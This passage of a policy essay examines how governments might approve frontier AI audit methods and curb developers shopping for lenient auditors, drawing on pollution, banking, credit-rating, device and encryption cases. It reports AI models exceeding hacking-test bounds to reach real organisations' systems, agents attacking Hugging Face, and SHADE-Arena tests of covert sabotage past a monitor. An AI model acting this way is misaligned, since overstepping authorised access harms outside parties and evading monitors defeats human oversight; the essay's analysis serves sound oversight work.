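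An official who had approved only written tests would probably have overestimated the danger of beginners using the 2025 models. Relying on the trial would have meant waiting until February 2026, six months after the last session, for a result about models that developers had since improved on. Officials could sensibly compromise by using written tests to decide when a new trial is necessary, though a test on which models already beat the experts may no longer show the next big improvement.

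Tests of a model's abilities also leave out its safeguards, which can fail without anyone noticing. According to a blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that its classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests, had a gap that the company didn't notice for eleven months. It then revised its past rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. An auditor who tested the filters only at release, and only where they worked, could have missed the gap and given them a good report.

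### Hacking and loss of control

Hacking tests come much closer to the real act than biology questions. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model must break into a simulated network and retrieve protected data, so success is direct evidence of ability. Britain's AI Security Institute ran such a test on Claude Mythos 5 in 2026, without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its general releases. The institute deliberately allowed internet access, as it normally did in hacking tests at the time. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

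With 43 runs, the 95% confidence interval for how often this happens is wide, from about 11% to 35%. A smaller test might have missed it altogether. If the true rate was nine in 43 and the runs were independent, an evaluator would have had about a 31% chance of seeing nothing wrong in five runs, and a 79% chance in a single run. An approver could reasonably require a minimum number of runs, which is easy to specify and check.

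The institute no longer allows internet access by default in these tests. This protects outsiders but makes the tests less realistic, because a real attacker can look things up and download tools. A government that approved a hacking test would be partly responsible for any damage the test caused, so it should approve the containment as well as the tasks.

Containment can also fail. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during hacking tests from the same evaluation partner. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the models online. The tests may have measured hacking ability, but they were poor evidence of how a model behaves when it knows its actions are real.

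The incidents also show how a review of records can miss cases. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records and found three of the four. In August, while gathering records to share with METR, it came across a batch that the search had missed, and then found the fourth. The company then scanned about 481 million records. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for closer review by Claude, and the company found no further cases as serious. The method for spotting incidents had worked on the records it covered, but the list of records was incomplete, which an auditor who checked only how well the method worked would have missed.

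Tests for loss of control are less direct than hacking exercises, because evaluators can't safely let a model try to escape its developer's control for real. They set up artificial situations instead. In SHADE-Arena, a test that Anthropic used on Opus 4.6, the model has to carry out a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. Mowshowitz reports that earlier models sometimes gave themselves away by mentioning the side task in their written reasoning. Opus 4.6 was much better at avoiding this, but it did worse than before under the test's other two conditions. Anthropic was confident that the lower scores were genuine, but Mowshowitz objected that it hadn't explained why. Evaluators can't tell from the scores alone whether the model was worse at sabotage, which would be good news, or the test had stopped drawing out its ability, which would make the scores nearly meaningless.

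Artificial tests also leave out conditions inside the company that uses the model. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents used internally at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating outside the companies' control. Assessing that risk requires knowing what permissions the agents have, who monitors them and how quickly anyone could stop them. These facts differ from company to company, so a test that a government approved for one developer's model could miss a serious weakness at another developer.

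### METR's October review

An outside review of Anthropic's August risk report best illustrates the problem. In that report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models as low, up from very low previously. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument on behalf of METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

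The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. They didn't have the employee-like access that Anthropic announced in the same month. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments.

Anthropic's argument has eight main claims, most of which support one of three reasons for reassurance. The company thinks its models are unlikely to be very good at doing harm covertly. It thinks they are very unlikely to have severe hidden flaws that affect everything they do, given its experience with earlier models, its training process and its tests. And it expects monitoring and other safeguards to prevent most disasters if a model does misbehave. If a model did have a pervasive hidden flaw, though, Anthropic considers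 it only somewhat likely that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe.

Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to the alignment training and safeguards. They thought the report fell far short of what anyone would need to rule out misalignment with confidence, and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to believe that its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have thought.

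The reason for an audit's verdict matters as much as the verdict, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a catastrophe requires a model to be capable of causing one, to be misaligned, and to get past safeguards that fail half the time. Because the evidence on alignment is weak, the chance of misalignment could be 1%, 10% or 50%. The risks below use invented figures for capability.

| Chance that the model is capable enough | Risk if the chance of misalignment is 1% | If it is 10% | If it is 50% |
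|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 80% | 0.4% | 4% | 20% |

As long as the model is probably too weak to do much harm, the assessor can be very wrong about its alignment without being very wrong about the risk. Once the model is capable enough, the same uncertainty about alignment means the risk could be anywhere from 0.4% to 20%. If an official approved the method because it produced a sensible result for the weaker model, the approval would also cover the more capable one, for which nobody knew whether the method worked.

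The official should therefore approve such a method only for models below a stated level of ability, and the approval should lapse when a model passes that level. This works only if someone can tell when a model has passed it. According to the blog commentary on the August report, models had reached the top of Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research ability, so those tests could no longer distinguish a capable model from a much more capable one.

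METR's review of another part of the report suggests that even a well-informed assessor may find it hard to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how far AI was speeding up the company's research. In their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), they agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. A licence that lapsed at that threshold might have run out in July without anyone acting on it.

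Arguments that a model is safe because its abilities are limited may not hold for long either. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR cautioned this might hold only for well-specified tasks, not messier work. Officials should demand better evidence on alignment and safeguards while limited ability still keeps the risk low, because it may be too late to gather that evidence once it is essential.

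### How access changes the result

METR had very different access in its October and November reviews, but the reviews also covered different risks, so comparing them can't show how much the access mattered. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) explain how access could matter in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They distinguish what an evaluator can do with the model, what the developer reveals about it, and how much time the evaluator gets, and they use these distinctions to define three access levels. These levels describe what an evaluator receives, whereas the assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose grade how much confidence the whole audit deserves.

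| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: the evaluator sends requests and reads the answers | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model with low risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box: the evaluator also sees some of the model's inner workings | Substantial | A significant jump in ability |
| AL3 | White-box: the evaluator can examine the inner workings in full and retrain the model | Comprehensive | A step change in ability, or a release that depends on the result |

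An evaluator with black-box access can find a lot, particularly if the developer supplies a version that doesn't refuse requests, but can easily miss rare behaviour. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer 0.3% of the time, an evaluator who asks the question 100 times has a 74% chance of never seeing that answer. With grey-box access, the evaluator may be able to see the probability the model assigns to each possible next word, and use these probabilities to calculate the chance of that answer directly.

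If a model does badly on a hacking test, an evaluator with white-box access can train it briefly on similar tasks and test it again. A large jump in its score after very little training would suggest that the ability was already there. The same access also lets evaluators look inside the model for signs that it recognizes it is being tested, instead of relying on what it writes, although methods for reading a model's inner workings are imperfect too.

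Better access can reduce false fails as well as false passes. An evaluator who sees an alarming result may need to know how the developer set up the model, or to rerun the test, to find out that it was a false alarm. Those checks take time, and according to Charnock and colleagues, Apollo Research and the AI Security Institute each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. Auditors couldn't repeat an eight-week laboratory trial in that time, so a government that approved such a trial would also need to guarantee enough time to run it before release.

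Developers have good reasons to be careful, because an evaluator with deep access could leak valuable designs, help attackers learn how to get past the filters or inadvertently pass one company's methods to another. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these risks with tools that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, secure reading rooms and records of who opened which file. The case for deeper access is strong in principle, but they base their levels on published work and discussions with experts, and they don't measure how far errors fall from one level to the next. An official therefore couldn't yet say how much AL2 reduces false passes.

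They match their levels to the standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's Code of Practice: AL1 to best practice, AL2 to the state of the art and AL3 to more innovative processes. If they are right, a developer could argue that black-box access is appropriate even for a model whose release depends on the result. An approver should set the level of access according to the claim the auditor wants to make. A successful black-box attack is enough to show that a model is dangerous, but a claim that it isn't needs much deeper access to support it.

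Access also helps the public less than it helps the auditor. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who complained that too much was missing. Even people who had seen the redacted evidence could interpret much of it in several ways, so an official would learn more from the unredacted version but might still not know what to conclude.

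### What a government could approve now

A government could approve hacking tests now as a way to detect dangerous capabilities. If a model breaks into a realistic network under the approved conditions, the auditor has shown that it can. An official can specify the number of runs, the tools, the computing budget, the removal of safeguards and the isolation of the test without predicting which attacks will matter most. If the model fails to break in, that is weaker evidence that it can't, and the official should accept it as reassurance only if a second team with more time or deeper access has also failed to get the model to break in.

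The design of trials with volunteers is also ready for approval. Statisticians have long known how to assign people at random, keep judges from knowing who is in which group, fix the analysis in advance and calculate how many participants a trial needs. Officials could require all of this and choose the size of effect that a trial must be able to rule out. They shouldn't let a developer use the result for a model the volunteers never tried, unless the auditor can show that the new model is no more helpful than the one they tried. Written biology tests are good enough to trigger such a trial but not to replace it.

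Every audit should test whether the model would misbehave, because any bad behaviour found is worth knowing about. But good behaviour in these tests shouldn't be enough to clear a highly capable model. Nobody knows how often the tests fail to catch a model that recognises it is being tested, and trials on models with deliberately planted flaws can only partly answer that question. For now, experts have to judge how much weight to give good behaviour, how to combine conflicting results, and whether anyone has overlooked a way the model could cause a disaster.

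This division fits badly with the FRONTIER Act's requirement that every element of a verifier's plan be adequate. For loss of control, an honest official could call a plan adequate only for models too weak to do much harm. Congress could solve the problem by allowing limited approvals that state which models, risks and kinds of conclusion each method is good enough for. A verifier would then need new evidence before clearing a model more capable than those its approval covers.

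## Do companies shop for lenient auditors?

Even if a government approves every auditor and method, a developer can still pick the approved auditor most likely to clear its model. It can also seek a favourable verdict by choosing among test results or approving governments. All three are forum shopping, but they need different remedies.

### How shopping turns small errors into large ones

Even if every auditor is honest and competent, a company can get a passing report for an unsafe model by hiring several auditors and publishing only the most favorable report. Suppose each auditor has a 10% chance of passing an unsafe model, and their mistakes are independent. If the company hires five, the chance that at least one passes the model is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. The company can then publish that report and withhold the others.

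In practice, auditors often make the same mistakes. If all five use questions that miss the same route to a weapon, the company's chance of a pass stays at 10% however many of them it hires. In an intermediate case, 5% of unsafe models have a danger that none of the five could find, and separate mistakes bring each auditor's error rate up to 10%. Shopping then succeeds about 28% of the time. Shared mistakes therefore make shopping less effective, but they also make honest second opinions less useful. The chance that all five auditors pass an unsafe model is one in 100,000 if their mistakes are independent, but about 5% in the intermediate case.

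Requiring companies to disclose every engagement removes most of the advantage of shopping for a lenient auditor. Suppose the auditors also wrongly fail 10% of safe models. A pass from one auditor, chosen in advance, is then nine times as likely for a safe model as for an unsafe one. If a company secretly hires five auditors and publishes only the best verdict, a pass is only 2.4 times as likely for a safe model, because 41% of unsafe models would get one too. But if readers can see that the five auditors returned one pass and four fails, they have strong evidence that the model is unsafe, since that result is 729 times as likely for an unsafe model. A company that thinks its safe model was wrongly failed can still hire another auditor for a legitimate second opinion, and readers can compare the reports.

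Companies would have to register each engagement before the work began. Otherwise, a company could end the contract when early results looked bad and say that no audit had taken place. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill text published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, would require a developer's public report on a new model to cover each assessment of catastrophic risk under the developer's framework, the results, and how far third parties took part. That is a good start, but a developer might argue that an abandoned engagement never became an assessment.

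Disclosure doesn't help when a company knows which auditor is lenient and hires only that one. The company then has only one engagement to disclose, and nothing about it looks suspicious.

Shopping among methods can happen within a single audit. In the earlier example of a danger score, 16% of unacceptable models passed at a threshold of 50. If the auditor runs the whole test three times and reports only the lowest score, that share rises to 40%. Reporting the average of the three scores instead lowers it to 4%. Government approval is well suited to this problem because an approved plan can set the tests, the number of runs and the rule for combining scores before anyone sees a result.

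When one government accepts another's approval, verifiers can shop among governments. A verifier that expects one government to refuse it can apply to a more lenient one, and its clients don't have to move.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how auditors behave when their clients choose and pay them comes from a two-year randomised trial in Gujarat, a state in western India that had required highly polluting plants to hire outside auditors since 1996. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran the trial with the state's pollution regulator and report it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. An auditor visited each plant in three seasons of the year, measured pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator.

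On paper, Gujarat had many of the safeguards that people now propose for AI. The regulator certified audit teams and recertified them every two years, and team members needed science or engineering degrees. A team could audit no more than 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row. Auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification.

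Audits were priced so low that some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements they reported. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, then about $200 to $300. Plants outside the reform paid 24,000 rupees on average, while doing the work properly at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000.

The trial covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly put 233 of them under new rules and left 240 under the old ones. Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges, which didn't compete for these plants' business, made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings. In the second year, pay depended on how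 closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Near the end of the trial, the researchers also sent the colleges to back-check a sample of plants under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the back-checks found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with only 19% of the back-check readings. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limits.

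The new rules cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and the same firm reported more pollution at plants assigned to it at random than at plants that had hired it. Its staff and instruments could evidently produce truthful readings, so weak incentives caused the failure in Gujarat, and better methods would have done little to fix it.

The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly in waste water. The improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for extreme violations, so plants slightly over the limit had little reason to respond to a more truthful report. An AI law that improved audits but gave officials few ways to act on bad reports might have similarly uneven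 effects.

The researchers can't say how much each reform contributed because they introduced them as a package. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, and auditors who had recently been back-checked became more accurate even at plants under the old rules, but these comparisons weren't randomised. The researchers argue that the reforms depend on one another. Paying auditors from a central pool doesn't stop plants from shopping for leniency if they still choose the auditor, and random assignment doesn't produce good work if the fee is too low to pay for it. Back-checks are weaker if a reputation for leniency still wins auditors clients.

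Gujarat later extended the reforms to the whole state. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* describes software, introduced in 2015, that assigns auditors at random so that neither auditors nor officials can choose who audits which plant. Industry pays a fixed price. J-PAL gives no figures for the accuracy of audits since then, so auditors and plants may have found ways around the new system.

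AI auditors would be harder to check than the Gujarat auditors. A second team can measure the particles leaving a chimney with the same equipment and treat its reading as close to the truth. But if two AI auditors disagree about whether a model could help an amateur make a virus, the second may be wrong. The Gujarat auditors also seem to have invented numbers, while an AI auditor can be lenient without lying, by stopping the search for dangerous abilities a week early or asking slightly easier questions.

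### German banks and their approved models

Banking offers a large test of what happens after a government approves a method. Under the Basel II rules, which took effect in 2007, a bank could use its own statistical model to estimate the chance that a borrower would default within a year. A lower estimate let the bank hold less capital (shareholders' money that absorbs losses) against the loan. In Germany, supervisors had to approve each model first, and the bank had to show that it had already used the model internally for at least three years.

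In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) studied the 45 German banks that took up this option. Supervisors approved the models in stages, so two banks could both lend to a company and estimate the chance that it would default, when only one bank's estimate determined that bank's capital requirement. For the same company in the same year, the estimates that determined capital requirements were 22% to 29% lower than those that didn't yet.

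The banks seem to have known the real risk, because they charged higher interest on the loans with the lower estimates, even to the same company. They also understated risk most where doing so saved the most capital. Among the loans that the banks rated safest, the average estimated chance of default was 0.06%, but 0.53% of borrowers defaulted. If the rules had used actual default rates, the banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for the unsecured part of the loans in the study, an increase of 76%.

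Weak incentives look like the main cause, although the methods made the errors possible. The extra error came from new loans. Banks didn't lower their estimates for existing loans when a model was approved, a change supervisors might have noticed. The models could include judgements about things like the quality of a company's management, and a bank that profits from a low estimate has little reason to record unfavourable ones.

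Behn and colleagues also consider an explanation in which nobody sets out to cheat. Each borrower may end up with the bank whose model happens to rate it most favourably, so that bank's new loans will include many of its model's mistakes, as in the five-auditor example. This probably contributed, but it doesn't easily explain why the same banks charged more for loans they had rated as safer.

Supervisors examined the models one at a time and didn't see the interest rates, so they were unlikely to spot a pattern that became clear once the researchers looked at all the loans together. Officials who approve plans for AI audits could have the same trouble. They might approve a sound test of hacking ability in 2027 and not notice that one verifier puts less effort each year into drawing out what models can do. Comparing results across verifiers would reveal this much better than rereading each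 plan. The analogy isn't exact, because the banks were assessing their own loans, while an AI verifier is a separate organisation that gains from leniency only if it wants to keep the client.

### Credit ratings and medical devices

Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that sold bonds generally chose and paid the agencies that rated those bonds. Two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite suggest that this biased the ratings. Griffin and Tang compared two teams at one agency, one that rated complex bundles of debt and one that monitored them. The monitoring team, which was further from the business side, was more accurate, and the gap between the teams' assessments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by bond sellers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by bond sellers had more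 business at stake.

The agencies also used weak rating methods, which badly underestimated how likely mortgages in different places were to fail together. Two loans that each have a 10% chance of default will both default 1% of the time if the defaults are independent, but up to 10% of the time if one fall in house prices makes both borrowers default. There was little recent experience of a nationwide fall, so an agency could choose an optimistic assumption without obviously cheating, and its incentives encouraged it to favour the seller.

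Frontier AI is more like this case than like Gujarat. Nobody has good data on how often models that behave well in tests turn out to be dangerous, so a lenient auditor can usually defend its judgment with a reasonable argument.

In 2008 New York's attorney general reached an agreement with the rating agencies under which they would be paid up front. An agency could then earn its fee even if the seller disliked the rating, but the seller could still hire a different agency next time. The FRONTIER Act similarly bans pay that depends on the result of a compliance audit, but this doesn't stop a company from giving next year's contract to another auditor.

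Europe's rules for medical devices allow manufacturers to shop among both certifiers and governments. The manufacturer of a higher-risk device chooses and pays a private certifier, known as a notified body. One national government designates each certifier, but the certifier's certificate allows sales across the European Union. A manufacturer can therefore avoid strict certifiers and those designated by strict governments.

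In the best-known failure, the German certifier TÜV Rheinland approved the quality system of PIP, a French company that filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. PIP knew about inspections in advance and hid the evidence before they took place. French authorities stopped the sales in 2010, after hundreds of thousands of women around the world had received the implants. Weak methods were mostly to blame, since even an independent inspector could have missed the fraud by arriving on an agreed date and checking paperwork instead of implants.

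Other evidence points to incentives. In 2012 reporters from the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* posed as the makers of a fictional hip implant with dangerous flaws and found certifiers willing to help them get it onto the market. The sting showed that a manufacturer could find a lenient certifier, but not how many real manufacturers had done this.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 addresses both problems. It requires unannounced inspections and brings experts from the European Commission and other countries into the vetting of certifiers. It also forbids a manufacturer to apply to two certifiers at once for the same assessment, and the manufacturer must declare any earlier application that was refused or withdrawn. An AI law could copy that last rule almost unchanged.

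### Pressure on AI evaluators

There is good evidence that AI evaluators depend on the companies they examine, but much less evidence on whether this changes their verdicts. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democrat in the California State Assembly, said evaluators had told her they must be careful because they want companies to let them back in. Her account is second-hand and she did not name them, but investigators working with METR have described a similar pressure themselves.

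Two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI in July and August 2026 examining how its agents had come to attack Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) disclose in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. They say this worry influenced judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their substantive conclusions. Their disclosure was unusually candid, and other evaluators may feel the same pressure without mentioning it.

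OpenAI set the dates the investigation would cover. The investigation did not cover earlier incidents during training, OpenAI's own investigation, or its plans to fix the problem. The company could redact non-public information, but Wijk and colleagues could describe the terms of their work and say whether redactions had removed anything important. OpenAI did more than it had to when the investigators pointed out gaps in the data, inviting them back twice and giving them more. But all of this was voluntary, and a developer that disliked the result could choose a more lenient investigator next time or have no investigation.

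METR took no payment for the work, but the team used about $400,000 of free credits for running OpenAI's models. The evidence included about 1,300 extremely long transcripts, so the investigators had to give much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, by the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the investigators used a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. OpenAI therefore supplied much of the analysis as well as the evidence. If models in that family tend to overlook the same kind of misbehaviour, the investigators might have missed it too.

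These gifts can be large. METR (2026) disclosed in August that an attacker had stolen access to one of its accounts and used about $600,000 of credits over three weeks, all of which a developer had given METR for free. METR was slow to notice the theft partly because its own tests use so much computing. Credits create a weaker conflict of interest than cash because an evaluator can't pay salaries with them, but an evaluator that lost them might have to run far fewer tests. Evaluators should disclose credits as fully as they would a fee.

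Each client matters more in a small market. An accounting firm with 500 equal clients loses 0.2% of its income if one leaves, while an AI auditor with five, about the total number of frontier labs, loses 20%. But a small market can also strengthen an auditor's position, because a developer that dismisses one of three competent auditors has only two left, and each has a valuable reputation to protect. Duflo and colleagues accept that concentrated markets can reward accuracy, but think recent American experience shows that reputation isn't reliable enough without oversight.

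None of this shows that a frontier developer has hired several auditors and hidden the worst report. But the public might not find out if one did. According to Brundage and colleagues, published information rarely reveals whether anyone softened or withheld a negative finding. Lawmakers could reasonably assume that developers will shop for lenient auditors, without accusing any of them of having done so.

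### Changing who chooses and who pays

In a hypothetical market, five licensed auditors pass 2%, 5%, 8%, 15% and 20% of unsafe models, an average of 10%, and developers know which auditors are lenient. If the auditors' mistakes are independent, an unsafe model's chance of passing depends heavily on how its auditor is chosen.

| How the audit works | Chance that an unsafe model gets a clean report |
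|---|---|
| The developer hires all five and publishes the best report | 42% |
| The developer hires the most lenient auditor | 20% |
| A lottery picks one auditor | 10% |
| A lottery picks two auditors, and both must pass the model | 0.9% |

These figures are based on the assumption that auditors would behave the same way under a lottery. In Gujarat, the same firms became more truthful when clients could no longer choose them, so a lottery might produce better results than those in the table.

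Pooled funding has the widest support of any remedy. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares AI audits to bond ratings before the financial crisis, and wants companies and governments to pay evaluators from a common fund. Jefferson Public Radio reports that Anthropic has endorsed the idea too. The fund could also buy computing power, so that investigators wouldn't have to accept it as a gift from the company they were investigating. But much of the problem would remain if developers still chose their auditors, because auditors would earn more by being popular with developers.

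The FRONTIER Act already includes a fee on large developers to cover the cost of their public registry, so Congress would not need a new way to collect the money. A larger fee could pay for audits, provided that someone other than the developers controlled the fund's spending.

Random assignment stops developers from choosing their auditors, but it is harder to arrange for AI than for textile plants. The Gujarat trial had 42 audit firms to draw on in its first year. A lottery among three AI auditors would leave little to chance if one lacked biologists and another had a conflict of interest. Auditors also need time to learn a developer's systems, as METR's 11-week stay at Anthropic suggests. Duflo and colleagues recommend longer assignments where getting to know a client is costly. A three-year term during which the developer couldn't dismiss its auditor would keep much of the benefit of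 random assignment, even if there were few auditors to choose from.

A lottery would also prevent the government from using auditor assignments to punish developers. An official who made the assignments could send the harshest auditor to a company that the president disliked.

But assigned auditors might get less help from staff than invited ones. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to satisfy the law, and that assessors then find it harder to win support for deeper changes. Strong legal rights to see records and interview staff would therefore matter more under a lottery than under today's voluntary arrangements.

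Using several auditors makes it less likely that one weak or timid team decides the outcome. A September 2026 letter signed by more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators suggested giving several groups the same access as a company's own safety staff, and called for evaluators to have full editorial control. The benefit of using several groups depends on who picks them, because a developer could invite only those it expected to be lenient.

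A second auditor also makes safe models more likely to fail. If each auditor wrongly fails 10% of safe models, requiring both to pass a model raises that rate to 19%. A third auditor who settles disagreements would reduce it to about 3%, but the share of unsafe models that pass would rise from 0.9% to about 3%. These figures again assume that the auditors' mistakes are independent, so a government that wants second opinions should approve more than one method.

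### When governments compete

The same arithmetic applies to governments that approve methods. Suppose three governments each have a 20% chance of approving a bad method and a 20% chance of refusing a good one, and they make their mistakes independently.

| Rule | Bad method accepted | Good method blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All three must approve | 0.8% | 49% |
| One government decides for everyone | 20% | 20% |
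| Approval by any one counts everywhere | 49% | 0.8% |

If the governments have no agreement, a developer that sells in all three places has to satisfy the strictest one. Under mutual recognition, each government accepts the others' approvals, so the developer can rely on the most lenient government. Under federal preemption, national law overrides state law, so everyone relies on one government's judgement.

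The FRONTIER Act would preempt state law. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, it would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and verification, or incident reporting. The office's summary lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law as examples of what the Act targets. Preemption would largely end shopping among states, and developers would no longer have to pay for overlapping audits. But a strict state could no longer require an audit that might catch what a federally approved method had missed. Companies that shop for leniency also have good reason to lobby for preemption if they expect the federal regulator to be lenient.

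SB 813 requires California to offer voluntary certification of auditors by January 2028. That certification might survive, because the federal summary refers to obligations on developers. A verifier that the federal government had rejected could still advertise California's approval. A developer couldn't use that verifier to meet its federal duty, but it could commission an extra report from it and publish that beside an unfavourable one from a federally approved verifier. Customers might not realise that only one of the two verifiers had federal approval.

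Nearly 30 countries have backed a joint statement calling for independent AI evaluations, according to Jefferson Public Radio. Accepting another country's auditors would go much further, and O'Shaughnessy thinks an international framework will be very hard to create before the United States has its own. Mutual recognition is appealing because a handful of competent auditors wouldn't have to repeat the same work for every government.

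In *Model-Based Capital Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025) note that national bank regulators weigh financial stability against the competitiveness of their own country's banks. A government hoping to attract an AI company might similarly license lenient verifiers, particularly since many victims of a catastrophe would live in other countries.

Governments could get most of the savings with a more limited agreement. Each would accept the others' licensed auditors only after joint vetting, as the EU now does with device certifiers, and would tell the others about every refusal and withdrawn application. Each could still re-examine any model sold to its own citizens and stop recognising an auditor whose verdicts proved wrong.

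## Does approval make methods too strict or outdated?

When a government vets audit methods more carefully, companies find it harder to shop for leniency, but the vetting can make the methods worse. Cautious officials may accept only methods that fail a great many harmless models. They may also take so long to decide that auditors keep using tests that no longer work, which can fail harmless models or pass dangerous ones. And once developers know which test the government has approved, they can prepare their models for it, which mostly leads to dangerous models passing.

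### What officials get blamed for

An official who approves audit methods has a reason to be stricter than the public would want. If the official approves a method that clears a model, and the model then helps someone kill 5,000 people, Congress will hold hearings and the official may lose their job. But if the official insists on a method that keeps a harmless model off the market, the patients its drug research would have saved will never know to blame the official.

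The earlier example of a danger score shows how large this effect could be. Acceptable models scored 40 on average and unacceptable ones 60, with a standard deviation of 10 in each group. If one model in 20 is unacceptable and the public considers a false pass 19 times as bad as a false fail, the best threshold is 50. If the official gets the full blame for false passes but feels only a tenth of the harm from false fails, the official's best threshold is about 38.5. Out of 1,000 models, using the lower threshold would prevent about seven false passes and cause about 380 more false fails.

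Industry can push officials in the opposite direction. Developers know what a delay costs them and are few enough to lobby together, while nobody knows who the victims of a future catastrophe will be. But large companies may want strict rules if their rivals can't afford to comply. Amuse on X, a conservative newsletter, cites a Cato Institute study that treats audit procedures as a natural place for this, because a big company can spread the cost of a compliance department over much more revenue. It's therefore hard to predict whether an approving official will favor strict or lenient methods.

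Fear of blame can also make an official keep a lax test. Suppose the approved test misses 16% of unacceptable models and a new one would miss 8%. Switching would halve the false passes, but if a disaster followed, the official would have to explain why they had abandoned an established test.

### Waiting for approved encryption

American federal agencies that encrypt sensitive information must use cryptographic modules (the software or hardware that does the encrypting) that meet a federal standard, FIPS 140. Under NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2016), an accredited private laboratory tests each module, and government reviewers then check the laboratory's submission. More than 1,000 modules have active certificates.

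The programme has had long queues since at least December 2020, when NIST warned of a significant backlog. ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* estimates that the whole process takes 18 to 30 months and costs more than $200,000, and says modules were waiting close to two years for review to begin.

The delay does the most harm when the threat changes. Engineers expect future quantum computers to break much of today's encryption, so they have developed algorithms to resist them. *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?* (Hurst, 2026) reports that OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, released a version with two of these algorithms in April 2025 and received its approval certificate in November 2026, about 19 months later. By December, only 23 of the 854 validation records that Hurst had collected covered either algorithm. Ordinary web browsers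 were already using post-quantum protection, so some customers bound by the approval rules had weaker protection against this threat than ordinary web users.

Even after OpenSSL gets a certificate, customers have to wait for the companies that build it into their products to test and release new versions. Some products contain their own copy of the library, which the customer can't replace.

Approval can also slow the repair of security flaws, because a certificate covers a particular version of a module. A company that fixes a flaw may need to have the new version validated again. Until then, a customer may have to choose between a certified module with a known flaw and a repaired one without a certificate. The programme has a separate revalidation route for publicly known vulnerabilities. Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP's FIPS 140 Queue* lists these revalidations among the few changes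 the programme agreed to accept for modules with temporary certificates.

These figures leave out the flaws that laboratories and reviewers caught, so they measure the drawbacks of validation but not its benefits. Still, they show that careful approval can leave people less secure when a better method is ready but not yet approved.

### Drug-development tools

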